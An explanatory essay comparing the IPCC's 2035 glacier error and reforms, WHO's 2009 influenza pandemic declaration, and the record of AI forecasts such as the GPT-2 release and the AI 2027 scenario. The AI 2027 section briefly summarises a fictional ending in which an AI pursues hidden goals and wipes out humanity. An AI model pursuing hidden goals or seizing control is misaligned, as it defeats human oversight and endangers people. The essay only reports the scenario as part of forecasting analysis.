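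The review editors had failed too, by not making the authors deal with Fowler's comment. The committee wanted review editors to pick out the most serious comments, so that authors would not have to give thousands of trivial ones the same attention. It also pointed out that the people in charge of each report chose its review editors, so the review was not truly independent.

The panel had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors, though critics had questioned Pachauri's work as an adviser to energy companies. The committee recommended a strict policy for everyone who prepares the reports, but did not investigate those complaints.

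### The panel's words for probability

The committee also criticized how the panel described uncertainty. The panel gives certain words fixed meanings, and the first working group used these in 2007:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | more than 99% |
| Extremely likely | more than 95% |
| Very likely | more than 90% |
| Likely | more than 66% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
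| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | less than 33% |
| Very unlikely | less than 10% |
| Extremely unlikely | less than 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | less than 1% |

The second working group mostly used a separate scale to rate its confidence that a statement was correct. "Very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance, "high" about 8 in 10, "medium" 5 in 10, "low" 2 in 10, and "very low" less than 1 in 10. The committee could not see why the panel needed both scales. Someone might have very high confidence that throwing two sixes with fair dice is extremely unlikely, but it is simpler to call it extremely unlikely. The glacier paragraph mixed the scales by combining "very high" from the confidence scale with "likelihood" from the other.

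A larger problem was that authors had attached high confidence to statements that were poorly supported or too vague to be wrong. One example was the claim that harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". The evidence was thin, and the words "up to" made the claim almost impossible to refute, even now that 2020 has passed.

Lay readers often misunderstand the scale. Studies the committee cited found that people tend to read the words as less extreme than the panel intends, so they underestimate the probability of very likely events and overestimate that of very unlikely ones. Readers also interpret the words very differently from one another, even with the table in front of them. They do better when the number appears beside the word, a result that later experiments have tested further. In 2003, Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag found that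 people expect a speaker to use stronger words for a more serious danger, and allow for the exaggeration. If the panel uses "unlikely" to mean the same probability for a disaster and a nuisance, some readers may take the disaster too lightly.

### What the panel changed

The IPCC (2012) announced in June 2012 that it had completed its reforms, after adopting most of the recommendations. It tightened the review rules, limited its leaders to one term in the same office from the next election, and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. It also set up a procedure for handling reported errors, which the committee had discussed but not formally recommended. The new guidance on uncertainty removed the odds from the confidence scale, so confidence now describes only the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The likelihood words kept their percentages, but later reports still usually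 give these in a footnote.

The panel was less willing to bring in outsiders. According to the IPCC, it kept an appointed official as head of its secretariat instead of electing an executive director. All 13 members of the new executive committee came from the panel's own leadership and support staff, according to Scientific American's *Major Reform Set for Intergovernmental Climate Panel to Restore Public Trust*.

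It is uncertain whether these rules would have stopped the 2035 claim. Authors can no longer use magazines as sources, which rules out the New Scientist story, but the chapter cited the WWF report, and authors may still use such reports if they check them. Fowler's comment was a better check, but it depended on somebody reading the papers. In March 2026 the IPCC (2026) was still discussing how to choose review editors and avoid drawing them from the same institutions as the authors they check.

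### What happened to public trust

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010 and found significant declines in belief in climate change, concern about its risks and trust in scientists. The share who thought global warming was happening fell by 14 percentage points, to 57%. Trust in scientists as a source on global warming fell by 8 points, but trust in television weather reporters fell by 10 and trust in the mainstream news media by 11. This suggests that part of the decline had little to do with the Climategate emails. Americans were also living through high unemployment and a bitter fight over health care.

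The working-paper version of *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* found that the loss of trust in scientists was mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Even afterwards, Americans trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming. The second survey took place in December 2009 and January 2010, so it mostly measured the effect of the emails rather than the glacier error. In Britain, a BBC poll in February 2010, after the panel admitted the error, found that 25% of adults did not think the world was warming, up from 15% in November, but the poll can't separate the effect of the glacier error from that of the emails.

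A Stanford University survey in June 2010 gives reason to doubt that either had much direct effect. About a third of Americans remembered hearing something about the emails, and 71% of those could recall no details, so only about one American in ten could say anything specific seven months after the story broke. (Stanford's account of the glacier error miscopies the correct date, 2350, as 2050.) Jon Krosnick, who directed the research, told colleagues they were overreacting and called a sharp fall in public regard for climate scientists "very unlikely", Big Think reported. He thought cooler weather mattered more, because it had persuaded some people that warming had stopped.

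Leiserowitz and colleagues are probably closer to right about conservatives, and Krosnick about everyone else. By September 2012, the share of Americans who thought the world was warming was back to 70%, almost its 2008 level. The panel had finished its reforms three months earlier, but they can hardly explain the recovery, since most of the public could not have named any of them. A hot summer and a severe drought are more likely causes. The partisan divide over climate science existed before 2009 and has continued since the reforms.

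The reforms mattered more to governments and scientists, because they use the reports and knew what had gone wrong. Governments kept commissioning assessments, and no error in the two published since 2007 has become nearly as notorious. This is only modest evidence that the reforms worked, because so many people now look for mistakes that a similar error would have been hard to repeat anyway.

### Himalayan ice and the panel in 2026

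The glaciers will not disappear by 2035, but they are shrinking faster than before. In 2023 the International Centre for Integrated Mountain Development, an intergovernmental body in Kathmandu, reported that glaciers across the Hindu Kush Himalaya had lost ice 65% faster in the 2010s than in the previous decade. It projected that they would lose 30–50% of their volume by 2100 if the world warms by 1.5–2°C, and up to 80% with much stronger warming. The Karakoram glaciers that Fowler had pointed to held steady for years, but they have begun to lose ice too.

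The panel's present troubles have little to do with errors. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave. In October, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on when the panel should publish its next three reports, and the chair, Jim Skea, called the meeting a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The governments could not agree on a budget either.

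Many richer countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three reports in 2028, in time for the UN's next review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. They argue that a rushed schedule would harm the science and make it harder for developing countries to take part. The argument has some merit, because hurried authors and unread papers contributed to the 2007 glacier error. But oil exporters also benefit if the reports miss the review. In *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, Bomzan (2026) lists the four timetables under discussion, in which the last report would appear between September 2028 and July 2029.

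Because the panel decides by consensus, a few governments can delay the rest. An AI body that decided the same way would have the same weakness. On 4 December the members agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore. In its press release, the panel welcomed this as a sign of resilience. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the first working group, called the release "misleading" because the work would go on only "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

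## The World Health Organization and the mild influenza pandemic of 2009

Unlike the climate panel, which got a date wrong, the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, got into similar trouble over a true statement. On 11 June 2009 its director-general, Margaret Chan, announced that a new influenza virus had started a pandemic, and by WHO's own criteria it had. But many people take "pandemic" to mean a disaster. When no disaster came, some European politicians accused WHO of declaring a fake pandemic that enriched drug companies.

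### What WHO knew, and what its phases measured

The virus, an H1N1 strain with genes from pig influenza, was detected in Mexico and California in April 2009. The news from Mexico was frightening. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), a review committee's report on these events, cites a study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring. Of these, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. The disease hit young people unusually hard. Outside Mexico, most cases were mild. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases.

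WHO tracked new influenza viruses on a scale of six phases. The top three depended on where a virus was spreading between people:

| Phase | What had to happen | Chance of a pandemic, according to WHO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A new virus from animals causes sustained outbreaks in a community | Medium to high |
| 5 | It does so in at least two countries in one WHO region | High to certain |
| 6 | It also does so in a country in another region | Pandemic in progress |

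The scale did not measure how ill people became. Keiji Fukuda, who led WHO's response, told reporters on 9 June that a move to Phase 6 would not mean the illness had become more severe. Two days later Chan declared Phase 6. She said that most patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully, and that she expected a pandemic of "moderate severity", at least in its early days.

The statement was careful, but governments had built their plans around the phases. According to *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" for vaccine that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Many countries had also based their plans on H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. The phases measured only geographic spread, so declaring a pandemic set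 off preparations for a much deadlier disease.

### The deleted phrase

For years, WHO had described influenza pandemics on its website as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, five weeks before the declaration, WHO removed the phrase without telling anyone and wrote instead that pandemics could be mild or severe. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and former member of the assembly, argued that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had changed the definition.

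He was wrong about the phases, because WHO's 2005 plan already defined Phase 6 by sustained spread in the general population and set no threshold for deaths. The review committee found that WHO's web manager had edited the web page because it described a bird flu scenario. But WHO explained the edit badly. A spokeswoman said the old definition had been an error, while WHO also maintained that its basic definition had never changed. Both statements could be true if the web page had never matched the official criteria, but anyone who remembered the old page had reason to be suspicious.

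### Deaths and unused vaccine

By late April 2010, laboratories had confirmed 17,919 deaths, a count that included only people whom doctors had tested. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* calls such counts the "tip of the iceberg" and warns against comparing them with the death tolls of earlier pandemics, which researchers had estimated from the rise in deaths from all causes. In 2012 a team led by Fatimah Dawood of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year (range 152,000 to 575,000). About 201,000 died of respiratory illness and the rest of heart disease and strokes.

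Ordinary seasonal influenza causes an estimated 290,000 to 650,000 respiratory deaths a year, according to *An Overview of Influenza Viruses and Vaccines*. Critics could therefore fairly compare the pandemic's death toll to that of a normal flu season. But seasonal influenza mostly kills old people, whereas Dawood's team estimated that 80% of those killed by the pandemic were under 65. In the United States, the risk of dying from influenza was seven times that of a typical season for children and 12 times for working-age adults.

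France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and later cancelled 50 million. By March 2010 it had vaccinated 5.7 million people and still had 25 million doses that would expire at the end of the year. Flynn put France's final vaccine bill at €365 million, or about €64 for each person vaccinated. Governments had surplus doses partly because they had expected everyone to need two, and one was enough in most cases. By December 2009 only about 10% of people in Germany, Italy, Ireland and Britain had received the vaccine.

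The vaccine also did some harm. In 2010 doctors in Finland and Sweden noticed that Pandemrix, made by GlaxoSmithKline, seemed to cause narcolepsy, a lasting sleep disorder. Finnish researchers later estimated about one extra case for every 16,000 children and teenagers vaccinated.

### Was it a false alarm?

WHO had warned that the virus would spread around the world, and it did. In *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation by the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies how people understand risk, said WHO's estimate of two billion infections had no scientific basis. He said only one or two people in a thousand had caught the virus during the Australian and New Zealand winter. But that rate matches the number of confirmed cases in Australia, about 37,000 among 22 million people.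 Blood tests can detect infections that no doctor saw. In 2013 researchers combined such tests from 19 countries and estimated that 20–27% of people had caught the virus in the first year. If the rest of the world was similar, 1.4 to 1.8 billion people were infected.

Under the cost-loss rule, whether the danger justified buying so much vaccine depends on how likely a severe pandemic seemed in mid-2009. Suppose a severe pandemic would have killed one in a thousand people in France, or about 64,000, and that vaccine arriving in late autumn would have saved a tenth of them. If we value each life at €1 million, which is low by official standards, the vaccine would have been worth €6.4 billion. Spending €365 million on it makes sense if the chance of such a pandemic is above about 6%. An order twice as large would require a chance above 12%. Few experts in June 2009 could have ruled out a risk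 of that size, so ordering vaccine was reasonable, though the largest orders are harder to defend.

The review committee reached a similar view and wrote that critics should judge WHO on what people knew at the time. It didn't entirely follow its own rule, because it cited the Mexican study, which a journal published later in 2009, and an American scenario from August of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths, which turned out about five times too high. Still, Mexican doctors had been treating the patients in that study since the spring, and governments had to order vaccine months before anyone could be sure how severe the pandemic was.

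WHO has a weaker case for what it did after the summer. Klaus Stöhr, who ran its pandemic planning until 2007, said it missed the signs from the southern hemisphere, where the winter flu season had been fairly mild. Fukuda replied that he would rather face a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine than a severe one with too little. That is a good reason to order vaccine, but it doesn't justify leaving the public unsure how worried to be. WHO kept the pandemic at Phase 6 until August 2010 because the scale gave it no way to show that the virus was widespread but mostly mild.

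Poland bought almost no vaccine. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, rejected the manufacturers' terms, which made the government liable for side effects and set a price two to three times that of seasonal vaccine. Kopacz looked wise in 2010, but a mild pandemic can't show whether her choice was a good one, just as the lack of major computer failures in January 2000 couldn't show whether Italy had done enough about the millennium bug. *Characteristics of Hospitalized Cases with Influenza A (H1N1)pdm09 Infection* reports that the virus put more strain on intensive care in Britain in the winter of 2010–11 than it had the year before. When seasonal vaccine ran short in January 2011, British doctors used the leftover Pandemrix.

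### The charges of 2010

Much of the investigation that Cohen and Carter published in June 2010 concerned advice WHO had given years earlier. In 2004 WHO had told countries to consider stockpiling antiviral drugs. Fred Hayden, who wrote that guidance, confirmed that Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. Hayden said experts had filled in declarations of interest for the meeting behind the guidance, and that he strongly supported transparency about them. WHO had not published the declarations and refused to release them. It had also prepared its 1999 pandemic plan with a scientific group funded entirely by drug manufacturers.

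Cohen and Carter did not show that any of these payments changed WHO's advice, and drug stockpiles had little to do with the decision to declare a pandemic. But later evidence supported their doubts about Tamiflu. In 2014 the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, analysed the full trial data and found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day. It found no good evidence that the drug kept people out of hospital.

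A more serious charge was secrecy. An emergency committee of 16 people had advised Chan on the declaration, and WHO had named only its chair, John Mackenzie, saying that anonymity protected the others from outside influence. Cohen and Carter identified three more members, one of whom had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from GlaxoSmithKline during 2009. The secrecy also hurt people who had nothing to do with the decision. David Salisbury chaired a different group, with publicly named members, that advised WHO on vaccines. He said that journalists had abused those members over advice they never gave.

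Influenza experts often work with the companies that sell the drugs, much as many experts on AI risk work for companies that build AI. Influenza expert Karl Nicholson argued that excluding everyone with such ties could deprive WHO of important information. Barbara Mintzes, a researcher on drug promotion, suggested consulting these experts but keeping them off the committees that make decisions. Her proposal would have met most of the objections, but it assumes that WHO can find enough people without such ties who know the subject.

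The second attack came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization that had 47 members at the time and is separate from the European Union. On 24 June its parliamentary assembly adopted a resolution based on a report by Paul Flynn, a British Labour politician. The resolution referred to "overwhelming evidence that the seriousness of the pandemic was vastly overrated by WHO", according to PACE (2010), the assembly's own account. Flynn called the outbreak "a pandemic that never really was", according to PharmaTimes' *Pharma slammed over “the pandemic that never was”*.

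Flynn was right to ask for the advisers' names, but he misread an important number. The British health department's figure of about 65,000 deaths was its worst case for planning, at the top of a range that began at a few thousand. Flynn wrote that the department had announced that these deaths "were to be expected". He had turned a scenario into a forecast, as happened with *The Limits to Growth*. The department had made this mistake easy by publishing a figure that was bound to become the headline.

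Chan replied in a letter on 8 June: "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*).

### What the Fineberg committee found

WHO had already asked a committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, to review its conduct. Fineberg seemed a good choice because in 1978 he had co-written a critical study of an earlier swine flu scare, in which the American government vaccinated over 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. But his committee was less independent than he was. By Cohen and Carter's count, 13 of its 29 members came from WHO's own roster of experts. One was Mackenzie, whose emergency committee was under review, and he later had to resign.

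The committee had full access to WHO's internal documents and held its hearings in public. It reported in May 2011 that it had found "no evidence of malfeasance" and no sign that companies had influenced the declaration. WHO had waited to declare Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. Flynn's own report supports this, since it says Britain, China, Japan and about a dozen other governments urged WHO to be cautious. WHO would have had no reason to wait if it had wanted to trigger the vaccine contracts.

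The review committee was much more critical of how WHO had communicated. WHO had no consistent measure of severity and never defined words such as "moderate". Five members of the emergency committee and one adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO thought none of these serious enough to exclude anyone, but did not publish them until August 2010. After declaring the pandemic, it stopped its regular press conferences, and it took almost five months to answer the charge that it had acted for drug companies. The review committee concluded that WHO's reluctance to admit real mistakes had made it less able to rebut false accusations. The climate panel made much the same mistake in the winter of 2009–10.

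The committee made 15 recommendations, including that WHO name emergency advisers when it appoints them, simplify the pandemic phases, measure severity every flu season and keep a public record of changes to its web pages. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, urged those states to support all 15, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*.

WHO adopted several of these ideas. It has named the members of later emergency committees from the start. In 2013 it replaced the six phases with four and told countries to act on their own risk assessments instead of waiting for the global phase to change. A few years later it introduced a method for rating influenza by how easily it spreads, how ill people become and how much strain it puts on hospitals.

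### Did the criticism make later warnings late?

Critics next accused WHO of acting too slowly. Guinea confirmed an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014, and by June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling the epidemic out of control. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000, and an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, called the delay unjustifiable. In 2020, critics made similar complaints about WHO's response to COVID-19.

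It is tempting to blame the attacks of 2010, because an organization that people punish for a false alarm has good reason to hesitate next time. If that were the main cause, WHO should have become slow to declare emergencies in general. Its record is mixed:

| Outbreak | Emergency committee first met | Emergency declared |
|---|---|---|
| MERS, a coronavirus | July 2013 | Never |
| Polio | April 2014 | May 2014 |
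| Ebola in West Africa | August 2014 | August 2014 |
| Zika | February 2016 | The same day |
| Ebola in eastern Congo | October 2018 | July 2019 |
| COVID-19 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 |

WHO declared the polio emergency three months before the Ebola emergency, and it acted on Zika before scientists had proved that the virus caused birth defects. In West Africa, the delay came before the committee met, and only the director-general could convene it. Chan was still director-general and Fukuda was still in charge of health security. The best circumstantial evidence for the theory is that these two, who had taken most of the criticism over influenza, were making the decisions again.

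In 2015 the Associated Press published internal messages from June 2014 in which WHO officials worried that declaring an Ebola emergency would anger the affected countries, damage their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO had also cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half for 2014–15. The criticism over influenza may have made officials more cautious, but these worries and the budget cut could explain the delay in declaring an emergency without it.

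The case for such an effect is even weaker for COVID-19. The emergency committee was divided when it first met, and WHO declared an emergency a week later, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf thought WHO could have declared the emergency at that first meeting. But the panel also called February 2020 a lost month, because most governments responded to the alarm by waiting to see what would happen. WHO did avoid the word "pandemic" until 11 March. In late February its new director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had said that the word did not yet fit the facts and might cause fear. The memory of 2009 may have influenced that choice, though nobody has shown that it did.

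There is somewhat better evidence that governments became less willing to prepare. Flynn had urged them to take "a more critical stand" on future pandemic warnings. In France, the press mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for years over the unused vaccine. The state's stock of surgical masks fell from about a billion in 2009 to little more than 100 million when COVID-19 arrived. But the cause of this fall is uncertain, because France had also decided to save money on storage and make employers responsible for their own supplies.

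### Alert levels and the American withdrawal

In June 2024 WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs these declarations, and added a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a disease must be spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing all this. The definition includes the harm a disease does, which the 2009 phases left out. In hindsight, the 2009 virus would probably not have qualified, because hospitals in most countries coped. But a committee meeting in June 2009 might still have found a "high risk", so the new level doesn't remove the need to judge an uncertain danger early. Negotiators also considered a lower level for earlier warnings but did not adopt it.

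The amendments took effect in September 2025, but the United States had rejected them two months earlier. It left WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. In his order, Trump criticized WHO's handling of COVID-19, its dependence on member states and the size of American payments, but did not mention the influenza pandemic.

WHO has thus lost its largest funder while its members are still working out the rules for the next pandemic. They adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its section on sharing viruses and vaccines for later, and they scheduled another round of talks for November 2026, according to WHO's *Ninth meeting of the Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG)* (2026). That same month, an emergency committee met about an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and WHO (2026) updated its advice on responding.

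## The record of AI forecasts and warnings

In 2009 WHO could compare the new influenza virus with three pandemics of the previous century, but people who forecast AI have no earlier case to study. Most of their public record is less than ten years old. Much of it concerns what AI systems will be able to do and by when, and forecasters have set some of those dates too early and others much too late. They have made fewer checkable claims about harm, and the dates for the most serious of these have not yet arrived.

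### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, described GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user gave it. Trained on about eight million web pages, it wrote passable English for a page or so. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It released a version less than a tenth of the size instead. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. Headline writers shortened this to "too dangerous to release".

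Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger versions in stages and watched for misuse. In August two young researchers published their own replica of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's warning included no probability or date, so nobody can say exactly how wrong it was. Delaying the release may have prevented some misuse, but probably not much, since a copy was public three months before the original.

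OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 in 2019 has become a standing joke. In April 2026 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, limited its new model Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations because it was so good at finding security flaws. That month somebody posted a 2019 article about GPT-2 on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. In that thread, surprisetalk's *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release* (2026), one reader asked for "a compilation of all these classic OpenAI moments", but also claimed to love the company's coding tool. Readers disagreed in a later thread, AbuAssar's *GPT-2* (2026). One thought the caution of 2019 had been fair, because nobody knew then what fluent machine-written text would do, but dismissed the alarm about Mythos as a gimmick. Another asked what a company could publish that people would accept as a genuine warning, and someone replied that it was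 almost impossible.

OpenAI's 2019 warning is a poor comparison for Mythos because OpenAI was guessing what other people might do with fluent text. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) says Anthropic's testers reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The software's maintainers can check such a claim by examining the flaw.

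### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder", which can do any programming task its best engineers can, faster and more cheaply. That system helps build better AI researchers, which build still better ones. Around the end of the year OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. In one of the story's two endings, the United States races China, and the AI turns out to have goals of its own and wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down in time.

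Dennis and Donella Meadows insisted that the computer runs in *The Limits to Growth* were not predictions. Kokotajlo's team, by contrast, wanted readers to check the scenario in "AI 2027" against events and included many figures for that purpose. But the title contains a year, and the team thought the AI described in the scenario would probably arrive later than that.

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland thought 2027 was roughly the most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. Kokotajlo gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, and Lifland, who built much of the forecasting model, gave it an even chance by 2031.

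The mode and median of an AGI forecast differ because AGI can arrive decades later than expected but not decades earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that it arrives in 2026, 18% for 2027, 14% for 2028, 10% for 2029, 8% for 2030, and the rest for later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 23%. The cumulative chance first passes 50% in 2030, which is the median. Newspapers could reasonably report this forecast as either "2027" or "2030".

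### A curve that reaches infinity

The team based its forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive partly on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI's success rate drops to 80%. That length is the AI's time horizon. In early 2025 the longest time horizon of any model was about 15 minutes, and it was doubling every few months.

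The forecasters gave about 40% to a curve with a constant doubling time and roughly the same to a faster one, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is

t = T(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)/a,

where T is 4.5 months and a is 0.1. As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and t approaches T/a, or 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts.

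In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym went through the team's code and published a long critique. The critic found that starting the curve at a few nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would not change the date when it reaches infinity, and that for 2030 the formula gives a number with an imaginary part. The team had run the model many times with different inputs to allow for uncertainty, but had kept the 10% and the 15 minutes fixed. The critic also thought the arguments for this curve were weak, and found places where the write-up misdescribed the code.

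An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so the idea is less absurd than it sounds. The faster curve has also done fairly well so far. Counting from March 2025, it gives a time horizon of 2.9 hours after 14 months, while steady doubling gives 2.2 hours. In May 2026 METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). But METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime, and one measurement isn't enough to show which curve is right. The curves differ much more after three years, when steady doubling gives 64 hours and the faster curve gives about 9,900, or five years of full-time work.

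Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly for that reason.

The team also found an error in a graph it had shared, which showed time horizons growing faster than the model implied. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that time horizons actually grew at 66% of the pace shown in the faulty graph, which made the forecast look much too fast. The actual pace was 104% of that in a typical run of the model that matched the story's dates.

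### The "delayed" doom of early 2026

During 2025, AI progress seemed slower than the authors had expected, and they said so. In January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories.

The team answered in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Several articles had compared the old modal year with a different kind of figure, the output of a new model with every input set to its median. Some had also attributed Lifland's more cautious settings to Kokotajlo, because the website displayed Lifland's by default. Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller shift:

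| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The team conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new modal year prominently. Critics of *The Limits to Growth* had to take the number 20 from a table inside the book, while *AI 2027* had its number in the title. The team later added a paragraph to the foreword explaining that it had never been confident about 2027.

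The delay seems minor compared with earlier changes in these forecasts. Kokotajlo's 2018 forecasts implied a median date for AGI of about 2070, and Lifland's median in 2021 was about 2060. By April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved about 40 years earlier and Lifland's nearly 30. If their recent medians are roughly right, their worst errors were in the early forecasts, which put AGI far too late, and no newspaper reported those errors.

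### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026 the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, it compared the pace of real progress with the scenario's. If the scenario took eight months to reach some level and the world took twelve, the pace was 67%. The team averaged the results by category and put the overall pace at about 65%. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but nearly half the weight in that average falls on computing power.

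AI 2027 predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, though its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was at most two months.

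The forecast date for a superhuman coder was March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028.

The authors chose how to combine the scores and graded their own verbal predictions, judging most of them correct. They admitted that one, about companies giving their models written rules of conduct, was already true when they published it. A reader complained in the comments that another depended on the word "frequently", which could mean almost anything. The US Energy Information Administration's reviews of its energy projections leave less room for judgment, because the staff apply the same calculation to every edition.

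FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the original timeline and thought its co-authors too hasty, made a looser comparison between the story and real events in April 2026. In the story, the leading company's AI becomes good at hacking as a by-product of learning to code, and Anthropic's testers said the same of Mythos. Companies in the story also withhold their best models from the public, as Anthropic did. Other parallels are weaker. In the story, officials sideline individual safety sympathizers in 2027, whereas in February 2026 the Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier, until a judge blocked the order. China, which plays a large part in the story, had done little that resembled it. FutureSearch acknowledged that nobody can measure how much of a story has come true. After listing the parallels, it moved its median forecast for the superhuman coder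 by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

### How 2027 came back

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2 April 2026) again moved forward the forecast dates for an "automated coder", meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that METR's time horizon seemed to be doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Another was a personal judgement by Kokotajlo, who was so impressed by a new Claude model that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

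In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. By then, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was November 2027.

The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) adopted a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7 times (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

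AI 2027's authors all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecast has returned to the year in the title ten months after newspapers reported that it had been postponed. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

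The speed-up is also an estimate, so it is not clear that this was a bad miss. METR said it would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at the low end AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues could not yet explain why their model had failed. They had published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the new modelling might contain errors. Their methods gave arrival dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

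### Progress that forecasters missed

Most forecasters outside this small group have been too slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants gave low odds to what AI went on to do by 2025:

| What happened | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
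| Best score on MMLU, questions from school and university subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

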